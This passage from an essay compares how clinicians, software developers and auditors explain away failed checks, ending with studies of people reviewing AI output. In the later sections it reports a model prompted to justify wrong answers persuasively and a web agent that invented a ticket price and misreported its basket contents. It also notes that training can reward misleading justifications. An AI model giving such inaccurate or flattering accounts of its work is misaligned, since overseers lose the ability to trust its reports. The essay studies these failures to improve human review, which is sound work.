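Some evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that alert volume itself causes the habit. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites an 86.3% override rate for allergy alerts, which rose over time. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of British nurses in which those who saw more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more alerts and reported less vigilance than those who saw fewer than 10. The review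 notes that the study can't establish the cause because it was a one-off survey that relied on self-report.

A Boston hospital's change of software in 2015 comes closer to an experiment. The hospital replaced its in-house system, whose alerts staff had tuned over the years, with a commercial one, and alerts rose about fivefold. Poly and colleagues' review includes studies of the hospital's intensive care units from before and after the change.

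| Alert type | Override rate, 2009–11 | Appropriate overrides, 2009–11 | Override rate, 2016–17 | Appropriate overrides, 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46% | 94% | 84% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 56% | 84% | 92% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 74% | 27% | 97% | 88% |
| Older patients | 87% | 57% | 2% | 14% |

If clinicians had only dismissed the extra false alarms and treated other alerts as before, a larger share of their overrides should have been appropriate. This happened with the kidney alerts, where the new system produced many trivial warnings about electrolytes. With allergy and interaction alerts, clinicians overrode far more, and a slightly smaller share of their overrides was appropriate, as one would expect if they had become less discriminating. The comparison is rough because the later study selected its alerts partly for severity and the new software showed them at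 a different point in the ordering process.

The last row suggests that fatigue alone does not explain the overrides. Clinicians overrode more than nine in ten interaction alerts but almost always complied with warnings that a drug was unsuitable for an older patient. The new system showed these warnings to all prescribers only when the drug was contraindicated, meaning that the patient should not have it, and the researchers thought they were probably the alerts most specific to the individual patient.

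Clinicians also tend to see outcomes that confirm their habit of overriding alerts. In the 2016–17 study, the patient received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and reviewers who did not know how each override had been rated looked for injuries of the kind the alert had warned about. They found 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. That sixfold difference is a strong reason to take the warnings seriously, but a single doctor would struggle to see it. Roughly five in six inappropriate overrides were followed by no such injury, so the alert looked like another false alarm. Even when there was an injury, a doctor could usually blame the illness, since the reviewers could attribute only four of the 56 injuries definitely to the drug.

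### Tests that developers call flaky

Software developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of a program, perhaps because a server was slow or the tests ran in an unusual order. In a developer survey, *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 73% said that a test is no longer fully reliable once it becomes flaky. The paper warns that developers may then start to ignore the test and miss an actual failure. A developer interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) had seen this happen, and said people ignore a result because "it is just a flake" when the problem is in the product.

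Unlike most clinicians facing an alert, a developer can test the excuse in minutes. A flaky test should sometimes pass when rerun, and *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) describes rerunning as the standard way to sort flaky failures from true ones. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, automatically reruns a failed test up to five times. If the test ever passes, the system labels it flaky and lets the build (a version of the program assembled from the latest changes) go through. Otherwise, the build fails.

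A pass on a rerun rules out only faults that appear every time, so an occasional fault may remain. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chromium test that tries to print an oversized image. The test timed out after 31 seconds, passed on the second run and was labelled flaky. Developers traced the failure to a huge demand for graphics memory, which occasionally crashed the part of the browser that handles graphics. The test was written to detect a crash in a different part, so the flaky label was fair, but the failure still came from a real crash.

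Haben and colleagues studied what a project would miss by dismissing failures because of a test's reputation, without rerunning the test. They collected 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds from 2022, containing about 1.83 million flaky failures and 17,171 persistent ones, which they treated as signs of real faults. They trained a standard classifier to recognise flaky tests from the words in their code. On later builds, 99.2% of the failures it labelled flaky were flaky, but it also gave that label to 1,768 of the 2,320 persistent failures (76.2%).

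Some of these misses came from tests that had been flaky before, so a check's history of false alarms is a poor guide to whether any one failure is real. Of the 2,415 builds that failed, 1,766 failed only on tests that had been flaky in some other build. A team that ignored every test with a record of false alarms would have had no warning of the faults in those builds, nearly three-quarters of the total. The Chromium system did rerun the tests, so the study shows only what such a policy would have missed. It is harder to know how often developers elsewhere dismiss a real fault as a flake, because a dismissed failure leaves little trace until the fault resurfaces.

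AI coding agents now submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or refuse. Ehsani (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,000 of them and found that the ones maintainers did not merge often failed the project's automated tests. Maintainers may have been acting on the failures, but the unmerged changes were also larger and touched more files, so the failures may not have been the reason. Merging a change despite a failing test would count as explaining away if the maintainer saw the failure and trusted an untested excuse for it, but a merge record alone can't show either. People may not be checking many of the agents' pull requests at all. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of them have no record of human review.

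### Repetition in the laboratory

In laboratory meetings that Fugelsang and colleagues recorded, molecular biologists also blamed the check first for most unexpected results, but they turned to theoretical explanations for most of the results that recurred. Clinicians, by contrast, tend to become more convinced that an alert is a false alarm when they see it again.

Both can be reasonable, because the repetitions are different. The biologists often repeated an experiment with a modified method or added control conditions, so getting the same result again ruled out some of the possible faults. A drug alert that fires for the tenth time comes from the same rule as the first nine, and the clinician has usually done nothing in between that could show whether the rule is bad. The biologists also had a reason to recheck that a busy prescriber mostly lacks. An unexplained result held up their next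 experiment, whereas a prescriber can override an alert and move on to the next order.

*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* also reports a controlled experiment on the effect of accumulating data. Thirty-two students read theories about whether a red pill could make people happy, some with a plausible biological mechanism and some without. They then saw 40 patients' results one at a time and rated how likely it was that the pill caused happiness, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the strong data, happiness was 70 percentage points more common with the red pill than with a blue one, and in the weak data it was 30 points more common. Strong data raised the students' ratings by 2.03 points compared with weak data when the theory was plausible, but by only 1.27 points when it was implausible.

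The discount shrank as evidence built up, and was statistically detectable after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40. With so few students, a small remaining bias could have gone undetected, and the students had no faulty incubator to blame. Still, the result fits what happened in the laboratories. People who are slow to believe an unwelcome finding can come to accept it if they keep examining the evidence, but overriding the check ends that examination.

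### When most dismissals are correct

Clinicians can fairly reply that their overrides are usually right. Park's *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts in a Seoul hospital's emergency department, where physicians overrode 92.9%. Only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant to the patient, and 92.4% of the physicians' responses were appropriate. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The great majority of the overrides were appropriate and did no harm, though the researchers identified seven injuries. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* observes that an override can reflect a duplicate message or a justified clinical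 decision, and not necessarily inattention or unsafe care.

The reply is correct about the typical override, but alerts exist to catch the exceptions. In Seoul, the researchers classed only 13 of the 382 alerts as successes, meaning that a relevant alert met an appropriate response. The physicians were right more than nine times in ten overall, but they responded appropriately to fewer than half of the 28 alerts that mattered. The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so it probably contains more noise than the system as a whole. The alerts were also lines of text that required no click, so some physicians may have failed to notice them rather than dismissed them.

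A high rate of correct dismissals can hide missed faults, as Chromium's test failures show. Of the 219,823 failures in the later builds, 2,320 pointed to real faults. A developer who dismissed every failure as flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time and caught no faults. The program that Haben and colleagues trained was right in 99.2% of its dismissals and caught about a quarter of the faults. A manager who looked only at the share of correct dismissals would have seen almost no difference between the two.

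The measure can also mislead in the other direction. Only 14% of the Boston clinicians' overrides of alerts about older patients were appropriate, the worst figure in the hospital's later results, yet they handled this kind of alert best because they complied with nearly all of them. To judge a reviewer's habit, one needs to know what share of the true failures the reviewer acted on. Most override studies don't measure this because they start from the overrides.

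It is uncertain how much harm inappropriate overrides cause, because few researchers have followed patients afterwards. Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. Judging by the totals in the later Boston study, only about a quarter of the 56 injuries followed inappropriate overrides, because appropriate overrides were far more common, though each was much less likely to lead to injury. In the worst case, a clinician overrode an alert about giving the sedating antidepressant trazodone alongside an HIV drug. The patient was also receiving an antipsychotic and had already had an abnormal heart trace on admission. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. The reviewers thought the drugs might have contributed.

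### Filtering the alarms with AI

If false alarms lead reviewers to blame the check, one remedy is to reduce false alarms. Hospitals have begun to use machine learning for this, and the early results are encouraging. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, published in 2026, describes MedAware, a system used at the Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the hospital's older rule-based software, MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that another system, MedGuard, raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and that clinicians accepted 56.55% of those alerts. These rates are hard to compare with the override rates of older systems because clinicians could accept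 an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record without changing the prescription, and because the study had no comparison group.

A filter, like a reviewer who dismisses alarms by type, trades fewer false alarms for more missed faults. When Haben and colleagues retrained their program on individual failures instead of the tests that produced them, the share of real faults it missed fell from 76.2% to 20.3%, but the number of false alarms it sent developers rose from 2,435 to nearly 19,000. Adding information about each test's past behaviour and running time reduced the false alarms but raised the share of missed faults to 42.3%.

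One approach described in the 2026 review of nurses' and physicians' responses is to suppress alerts based on how each prescriber has responded in the past. A program trained on those responses learns which alerts clinicians dismiss, whether or not they should. At the teaching hospital where only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-related suggestions were appropriate, it could learn to suppress the alerts that clinicians most often got wrong. Clinicians would then never see the failed check, so they would have nothing to explain away. AHRQ PSNet's *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (2024) summarises a review of such filters. The studies in that review reported fewer inappropriate alerts, but none reported testing its filter on outside data.

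## Accepting the explanation offered by the party being checked

In some kinds of review, the party being checked supplies the excuse for a failed check, whereas a doctor who overrides an alert usually has to think of one. ChatGPT did this when it told Schwartz that its cases were reliable. Asking that party is sensible because it often knows why the check failed, but it may be wrong or want the work to pass. Auditors face this problem in almost every engagement, because their job includes asking a company's managers about figures that look odd.

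### How auditors investigate an odd figure

In an analytical procedure, an auditor estimates what a figure in the accounts should be and compares the estimate with what the company reported. Bedard and Maroney's *Analytical Procedures*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of estimating a hotel's revenue from its room occupancy. Suppose a hotel has 200 rooms, fills 70% of them and charges $150 a night. It should take in about $7.7 million a year. If it reports $9 million, the two figures differ by about $1.3 million, so the check has failed and the auditor has to find out why.

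The gap may come from a misstatement, such as sales that never took place, or from a real change in the business, such as higher prices. Auditors call the second, benign kind of cause a non-error explanation. The auditor should then check the explanation against evidence, decide whether it accounts for enough of the gap, and look for another if it does not.

In practice, how auditors respond to a gap depends on the stage of the audit. In 1996 Hirst and Koonce interviewed auditors from each of the six largest accounting firms. According to Bedard and Maroney's summary of the interviews, auditors who found a gap during planning usually asked the client for the reason and did little or no follow-up. Later, when they were using the procedure as evidence that a balance was correct, they also thought of explanations themselves or asked colleagues, and they looked for corroboration.

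Light follow-up during planning is defensible because the auditor is still deciding where to look. An unexpectedly high inventory figure should lead to more tests of inventory, and those tests can find any error, whatever the client said. Light follow-up is no longer defensible if the client's explanation persuades the auditor to skip those tests.

### How an early explanation narrows the search

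Bell and Wright (1997), in *When Judgment Counts*, warn that a plausible but incorrect explanation from management can keep an auditor from considering other causes, because testing it may use up the time budget. Bell and Wright advise auditors to list likely causes themselves before speaking to management.

Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, describe a psychological mechanism that could produce this narrowing even without time pressure. When an auditor sees the client's figure before estimating what it should be, facts that fit the figure are easier to recall than facts that don't, so the estimate is close to that figure. Those facts stay easy to recall when the auditor tries to explain the remaining gap, which makes innocent causes seem more plausible. The auditor then looks for evidence of innocent causes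 and drops the others early, partly because the knowledge that would support the others is harder to recall.

To test this, they gave senior-level auditors the client's current figures either before or after the auditors had formed an expectation. Those who saw the figures first favoured explanations that implied the balance was correct, and gave more weight to information supporting them. Those who saw the figures afterwards were significantly more likely to find the material misstatement. The experiment varied when auditors saw the figures, not when they heard an explanation, so it supports Bell and Wright's warning only indirectly. But an explanation from management seems at least as likely to bias auditors in this way, since management is then telling them directly which facts to recall.

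Counting an auditor's follow-up requests would not reveal a bias towards the client's figure. In earlier studies that Pike and colleagues review, auditors whose estimates were biased in this way asked for additional information about as often as the others did.

Managers can also steer an audit before any check has failed. Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, gave auditors financial statements containing an error that allowed the company to meet its earnings target. In some versions, management said the risks lay in a different part of the accounts. When that part was clean, the auditors were unlikely to find the real error. When it contained easy errors management had planted as a distraction, they did better than in any other condition. Luippold had suggested beforehand that auditors who find nothing wrong where they were told to look might conclude the rest is accurate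 too, while finding errors might make them more suspicious. The auditors who missed the error had nothing to explain away, but they too had relied on management's account of where problems were likely to be.

### Accepting an explanation without corroboration

*Analytical Procedures and Audit Planning Decisions* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001) summarises an experiment by Steven Glover, James Jiambalvo and Jane Kennedy on when management's explanation could persuade auditors not to do further tests. The researchers asked 67 practising auditors to plan the audit of a hypothetical company. An analytical procedure had revealed a large, unexpected fluctuation, and management had explained it. The researchers randomly assigned the auditors to four conditions, which differed in how much evidence supported the explanation and whether management had an explicit incentive to misstate the results. Under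 auditing standards, auditors were supposed to revise their plan when an explanation lacked corroboration.

When management's explanation of an unexpected figure had little corroboration, 25% of the auditors revised their plans if management had no explicit incentive to mislead them. If management did have such an incentive, 56% increased their planned tests and the other 44% left their plans unchanged.

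With about 17 auditors in each condition, these percentages are imprecise. Leaving a plan unchanged is also less serious than signing off the accounts, because the tests already in the plan would still go ahead and might catch a misstatement. Still, the auditors who left it unchanged did nothing in response to a failed check. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had already identified the same habit, willingness to accept management's representations without corroboration, as a major concern from litigation and audit failures.

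An auditor who has only the explanation can still test whether it accounts for the whole discrepancy, as long as it includes figures. If the hotel's managers say they raised summer prices, the auditor cannot tell whether that accounts for $1.3 million. If they say they charged $30 more for 92 nights, the auditor can multiply by the 140 occupied rooms and get about $390,000, which leaves more than $900,000 unexplained. Bell and Wright report that many auditors who settle on an incorrect explanation can easily rule it out by asking whether it accounts for the discrepancies.

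Anderson, Kadous and Koonce (2004), in *The role of incentives to manage earnings and quantification in auditors' evaluations*, found that auditors may not use the numbers in an explanation to judge it. They gave 113 experienced auditors an explanation that attributed an unexpected fluctuation in revenue to something other than error. The explanation included figures for some auditors but not for others, and management's incentive to manipulate earnings also varied. The researchers expected both factors to affect how persuasive the auditors found the explanation, but only the incentive did. When manipulation seemed unlikely, the auditors did not consider what the figures implied about whether the explanation was sufficient.

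The auditors in both experiments were right to consider motive, because a motive to mislead makes a misstatement more likely. But the absence of a motive does not show that an explanation is true. Honest managers can be mistaken about why revenue rose, and a price increase that accounts for a third of the gap leaves the other two-thirds unexplained, whoever reports it.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much an uncorroborated explanation should lower the estimated chance of error. The output discussed earlier had a 32% chance of being wrong after one failed check. If the AI could offer a plausible innocent explanation for 95% of sound outputs and 90% of wrong ones, hearing the explanation would lower that chance only to 31%. If it could do so for only half of wrong outputs, the chance would fall to 20%, still well above the 9% threshold for rejection.

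### Review by a second auditor

Accounting firms guard against auditors accepting explanations too easily by having a more senior auditor review their working papers. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk*, studied how well this review protects against Type II errors, which here means accepting a client's innocent explanation when the accounts are misstated. Earlier studies had found that the auditors who prepare the papers mainly look for evidence that confirms an explanation, and rarely consider alternatives unless told to. The reviewer sees the explanation for the first time, but receives it from two people who may want it accepted, the client and the junior colleague who has already written it up as a conclusion.

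Ballou gave the papers for one analytical procedure to reviewers from two international accounting firms who had specialist knowledge of financial services. Some received a memory aid designed to help them recall relevant knowledge, some received an instruction to write review notes, and some received both. The memory aid reduced the risk of wrongly accepting the client's explanation, while the instruction to write notes, which was standard practice, increased it. The two effects cancelled out when reviewers received both.

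Ballou suggests that this happens because attention is limited. Reviewers also have to check that the papers are legible, consistent and complete, and writing notes about all of this may leave less attention for asking whether the client's explanation is true. The effects were larger among reviewers who were already more prone to accept the explanation. Those reviewers were more concerned about the cost of extra procedures and about matters such as documentation. The experiment shows that a form of review meant to increase care can make reviewers more likely to accept a bad explanation. It compared groups of reviewers with each other, so it does not show how many bad explanations a review catches compared with having no review.

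### Wirecard's missing balances

Auditing rules rank evidence from independent outside sources above a company's own word. At the German payments company Wirecard, evidence that appeared to come from outside did not provide an independent check. Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020 after disclosing a €1.9 billion hole in its accounts, according to Reuters' *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over Wirecard scandal* (2023). By then, the accounting firm EY had given the company clean audit opinions for more than a decade, The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports.

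Much of the cash was supposedly in escrow accounts, where a third party holds money on another's behalf. The Singapore Police Force's *Two individuals convicted and sentenced for falsification of accounts* (2026) states that R. Shanmugaratnam, a director of the accounting company Citadelle, issued 13 confirmation letters between March 2016 and April 2018. In them, he falsely told Wirecard, its subsidiaries and its auditors that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion of Wirecard's money. A Singapore court convicted him in September 2025, along with James O'Sullivan, a businessman who had instigated five of the letters. The Week's *Indian-origin Singaporean sentenced to 10 yrs in connection with Wirecard AG fraud* (2026) reports that both men had taken instructions from senior Wirecard executives. The letters therefore gave auditors Wirecard's own claim on Citadelle's letterhead.

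A director of a second firm, Strategic, had signed seven more letters about balances that did not exist. The Singapore Police Force's *Director convicted and jailed four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence* (2024) records his admission that he signed them at Shanmugaratnam's request and made no effort to look at the bank account. Because he had checked nothing, his letters added no evidence for what Shanmugaratnam wanted him to write, although they looked like confirmation from another source. Letters that share one origin do not count as separate confirmations, and neither do repeated lookups that share one fault.

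Responsibility is less settled in the Wirecard case. In April 2023 the German audit watchdog APAS fined Wirecard's auditor, EY, €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years. APAS found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018, though The Independent notes that EY could challenge the decision in court. EY blamed a sophisticated global fraud. GRIP's *EY banned and fined by German regulator over Wirecard work* reports that there was still no decision on whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently.

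Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, is on trial in Munich and says that a fellow executive, Jan Marsalek, deceived him. Marsalek is a fugitive (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess in München*, 2026). In September 2026 the judges called Braun's claim to be a victim baseless (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess*), but the verdict is not due until 14 January 2027 (Heute, *Vor Wirecard-Urteil*, 2026).

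Neither the convictions nor APAS's fine shows what the auditors thought when they read the letters. The auditors may have had doubts and accepted the letters as an answer, which would be explaining away, or they may have thought the check had passed.

### When a model justifies an answer

A manager has to come up with an explanation that fits the books, but a language model can write a fluent one for almost any answer in seconds. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how such explanations affect people who are checking the answers. They gave 162 members of the US public answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found, which an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had deliberately written these, with a model's help, to look as plausible as the correct ones. For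 example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut their raids on capercaillie nests from 53% to 22%, but the wrong answer said that the feeding had raised breeding success by 35%.

Each participant judged up to 15 answers with one kind of support. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages a search method ranked most relevant, and the third saw a model's explanation of the answer without the article.

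| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, is calculated from the two before it. With 30% of answers wrong, it equals (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. People who read a model's explanation accepted about three in five wrong answers, more than twice the share among people who had the article. Irons and colleagues also tested performance on the wrong answers directly and found it significantly worse with the model's explanations than with either alternative.

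Most of this does not show up in overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the three groups. People who read the explanations accepted nearly all the correct answers, which made up for many of the wrong ones they accepted. People who saw passages rejected correct answers more often, about 16% of them. The best support therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the total harm per 100 answers would be about 180 units with the model's explanations, 85 with the full article and 69 with the passages.

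The study's design limits how far the result applies to AI explanations in general. The prompt told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong, but participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Rather like readers of Citadelle's letters, they believed they were getting an independent check when they were mostly getting arguments for the answer. Their trust was therefore more reasonable than it appears from the numbers alone. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead of justifying it. The researchers kept those explanations in the study, so a model that always argued for the answer might have misled people more.

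The explanations may have worked by raising trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Participants who saw them rated their trust in that AI at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article, although they did not rate the explanations themselves as more trustworthy than the articles or passages. Trust in the AI was correlated with accepting its answers, but trust in the supporting material was not. The explanations were harmful mainly for answers that summarised or listed several things, which are harder to check against a single sentence.

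It is less clear how many of these people noticed a problem and explained it away. Without the article, participants who doubted an answer could check it only against the explanation, so for many the check was inconclusive at best. This gap in the data is common in the field. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews studies of people using AI advice and observes that nearly all of them measure reliance, but they often don't measure scepticism or verification.

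### Agents that show their steps

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching websites and running code, and usually give the user a record of those steps, called a trace. A trace should be better than a justification written afterwards, because it contains details that a user can check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and the researchers recorded the reasons participants gave for their decisions.

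In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said that this rather defeated the point. The agent had offered no explanation, but the participant accepted the work anyway, saying, "I'm just gonna trust it."

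The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. A flowchart emphasised the agent's process. A text with links to screenshots gave the answer and briefly explained how the agent had reached it. A checklist set out what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants made 23 judgements of wrong outputs with each format, and were correct in 9 (39%) with the flowchart, 12 (52%) with the linked text and 15 (65%) with the checklist. The ranking is only suggestive because these numbers are small and each format came with different tasks.

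Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong output at least once by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others pointed to the presence of evidence. One of them said the display showed support for every criterion they could think of. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an earlier study in which chatbot users were confident even when their accuracy was low, and several preferred chatbots to web search because the answers "sounded reasonable".

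A reasonable plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. The right way to answer the aquarium question is to visit the aquarium's website, find the prices and multiply by four, but an agent that invents one of the prices follows the same outline. The steps helped when participants compared them with the task's requirements. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read a review to see whether its author had a child, which the question called for. Participants struggled when a display hid the process, and they went back to the full trace most often when using the checklist.

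For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the checklist with the full trace, and compared it with a standard display. Twelve new participants judged eight outputs each, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose slightly, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the standard display to 37 with the new interface, and people who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner. But the reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display. With the new interface, their average confidence in those mistaken judgements rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, although the size of the increase is very uncertain with so few cases.

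The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks misled participants. They had written the ticks by hand to match the agent's report, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. The ticks looked like the results of a check but only repeated the agent's claims. A participant in the first study also relied on the agent's own account. The agent had recorded in its log that it put three items in a shopping basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser contained two. The participant could have found the error by looking at the basket, but not by rereading the log.

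### Managers and models

Managers and AI agents usually have more information about the work than their reviewers do. A finance director knows which contracts make up the revenue figure, and an agent has opened pages that its user has not. Asking them is often the quickest way to find the true cause of a failed check.

Many managers have a clear motive to mislead auditors. Luippold cites a conference survey in which 45% of the chief financial officers said that senior executives had asked them to misrepresent the company's results. An AI system may have no comparable stake in the answer, so a reviewer who judges explanations by motive, as the auditors in the experiments did, could check its work less carefully. The auditors who saw no explicit incentive extended their tests only a quarter of the time. But a model can give a misleading justification without any such motive. In the study by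 Irons and colleagues, an instruction in the prompt was enough to make a model do this. Training that rewards a system for winning reviewers' approval can have a similar effect.

Managers also have something to lose by lying. The law requires them to deal honestly with auditors, and the Singapore court sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years in prison. Penalties like this do not stop every fraud, but they deter some people from giving false explanations, so a manager's explanation carries at least some information. A model faces no such penalty, and it may not have access to the true reason. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point to research in which an AI system's explanation of its answer did not reflect how it had produced the answer. A manager who is asked about a gap can at least look up what happened, while a model may just write the kind of explanation that usually follows such a question.

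An auditor depends on the client for many of the records, but an AI agent's sources are often public, so its user can open the same website. In the third study, participants were free to use a browser and many did the task again themselves, which may be why accuracy was so similar with the two displays. Several said they would not do this in everyday use, especially when little was at stake. They would then have only the agent's explanation to rely on.

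## Treating the failure as an isolated slip

A reviewer who finds a wrong figure or an invented source can correct it and accept everything else. Correcting it is right, but accepting the rest assumes that the error is isolated. If nobody has tested that assumption, the reviewer is explaining the failure away. The assumption matters most when the reviewer has checked only part of the work, which is common with AI output because there is so much of it. Auditors also check only part of a company's records, and researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about when an auditor may treat an error as isolated.

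### One error in a sample of 60

Suppose a company has 6,000 invoices, an auditor checks 60 of them at random, and one is wrong. Each invoice in the sample represents 100 of the total, so the auditor can estimate that about 100 invoices are wrong. Auditors call this projecting the error. After correcting the one invoice, the auditor should expect about 99 wrong ones to remain, whereas an auditor who treats the error as isolated expects none.

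The estimate of 100 is uncertain, so auditors also calculate an upper limit, often at 95% confidence. *Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts* (Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual multipliers. The auditor multiplies the number of items each sampled item represents by 3 if the sample is clean, or by 4.75 if it contains one error. The table assumes the auditor can tolerate errors in up to 5% of the invoices.

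| | Error treated as isolated | Error projected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices expected after the correction | 0 | 99 |
| Upper limit on wrong invoices | 300 (5%) | 475 (7.9%) |
| Decision | Accept | Do more work or reject |

If exactly 5% of the invoices are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 4.6% chance of containing no errors and a 14.5% chance of containing one. An auditor who accepts only after a clean sample will accept such a batch about one time in 22. If the auditor also accepts after correcting a single error, the rate rises to about one time in five.

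The wrong invoice could still be the only one, but then the auditor would have been unlikely to find it. A random sample of 60 has a 1% chance of including a single bad invoice among 6,000. If 100 are bad, the chance of finding exactly one is about 37%. These figures hold only for random samples. A reviewer who looks up the three most suspicious references in a paper can't extrapolate to the rest in the same way.

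### Why auditors don't project errors

In 1986 the accounting researchers Burgstahler and Jiambalvo described the problem with an urn of black and red balls, in which the red ones are errors. An auditor draws a sample that includes a red cube and must decide whether to count it as one more red object or as an oddity that is not evidence about the rest of the urn. In the invoice example, the first approach gives an estimate of 100 errors and the second an estimate of one.

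Burgstahler and Jiambalvo advised against treating an error as isolated because it seems unique, since accounts that contain one unusual error may also contain unusual errors of other kinds. No two accounting errors are identical, so an auditor who looks closely enough can find something unusual about any of them. According to Hendriks and colleagues' summary, a large majority of auditors nevertheless preferred to isolate errors that seemed unique. Investigating an error may encourage this, since each new detail makes it look less like the others.

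Auditors also leave errors out of the estimate in real audits. *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors* (Elder and Allen, 1998) examined audit files on inventory and unpaid customer bills from three large firms. The auditors often did not project the errors they found to the whole account, and the reason they documented most often was that the error was too small to matter. But if each sampled item stands for 100 items, a €50 error in the sample suggests a €5,000 error in the accounts. Elder and Allen also found that the auditors did not explicitly consider the risk that their sample was unrepresentative.

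For large errors, auditors seem to have relied more often on containment, the argument that an error could occur only in one part of the accounts. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency on Projection*, Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (1994) found that containment information strongly affected whether auditors projected an error, however common the error seemed. Training and experience may help. *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions* (1997) reports that, among 141 auditors judging six errors, those with relevant experience and those from firms with more structured methods were more likely to project the errors. In *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors* (2003), 78 government auditors tended to project systematic errors.

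Containment is a better argument than uniqueness because the auditor can test it. Wheeler, Dusenbury and Reimers go further in *Projecting sample misstatements to audit populations* (1997), arguing that isolating an error can make the estimate more accurate. Suppose the urn holds 6,000 objects and the cube is the only red one. An auditor who always projects will estimate zero errors in 99 samples out of 100 and 100 errors in the other. These estimates are right on average, but one in 100 is far too high. An auditor who ignores cubes is always off by just one. The argument is correct if the auditor knows that the error won't recur, but that is usually in doubt.

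Hendriks and colleagues, who studied the question for the Netherlands Court of Audit, were not persuaded either. They describe an auditor who samples 100 euros from an account of €1 million and can tolerate €40,000 of errors. The sample contains one error, in a staff cost, which puts the upper limit on errors in the whole account at €47,500, so the account fails. The auditor then reasons that such an error can occur only in staff costs, checks all €200,000 of them, and finds errors of €5,000. The sample from the other €800,000 was clean, which gives that part an upper limit of €30,000. The total is now €35,000, so the account passes.

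This auditor does much more than correct one item, but can still approve far too many accounts that should fail. In one calculation, 5% of an account is wrong, the errors are spread evenly over 17 parts, and the auditor fully checks every part in which the sample found an error. The auditor should wrongly approve such an account at most 5% of the time, but does so 59% of the time. The parts that aren't fully checked look clean only because the sample missed their errors. An auditor who considers every error unique will almost certainly approve the account even when 11% of it is wrong, nearly three times the tolerable share.

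The mathematicians looked for bad cases, so these figures show how badly the method can fail, not how often. The risk of wrongly approving the account stayed within 5% when two parts were fixed in advance and the sample was at most twice the minimum size. They considered it crucial whether the auditor draws the boundaries before or after seeing the sample, because a creative auditor who has already seen it can find a suitably small part for any error.

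### The anomaly rule in ISA 530

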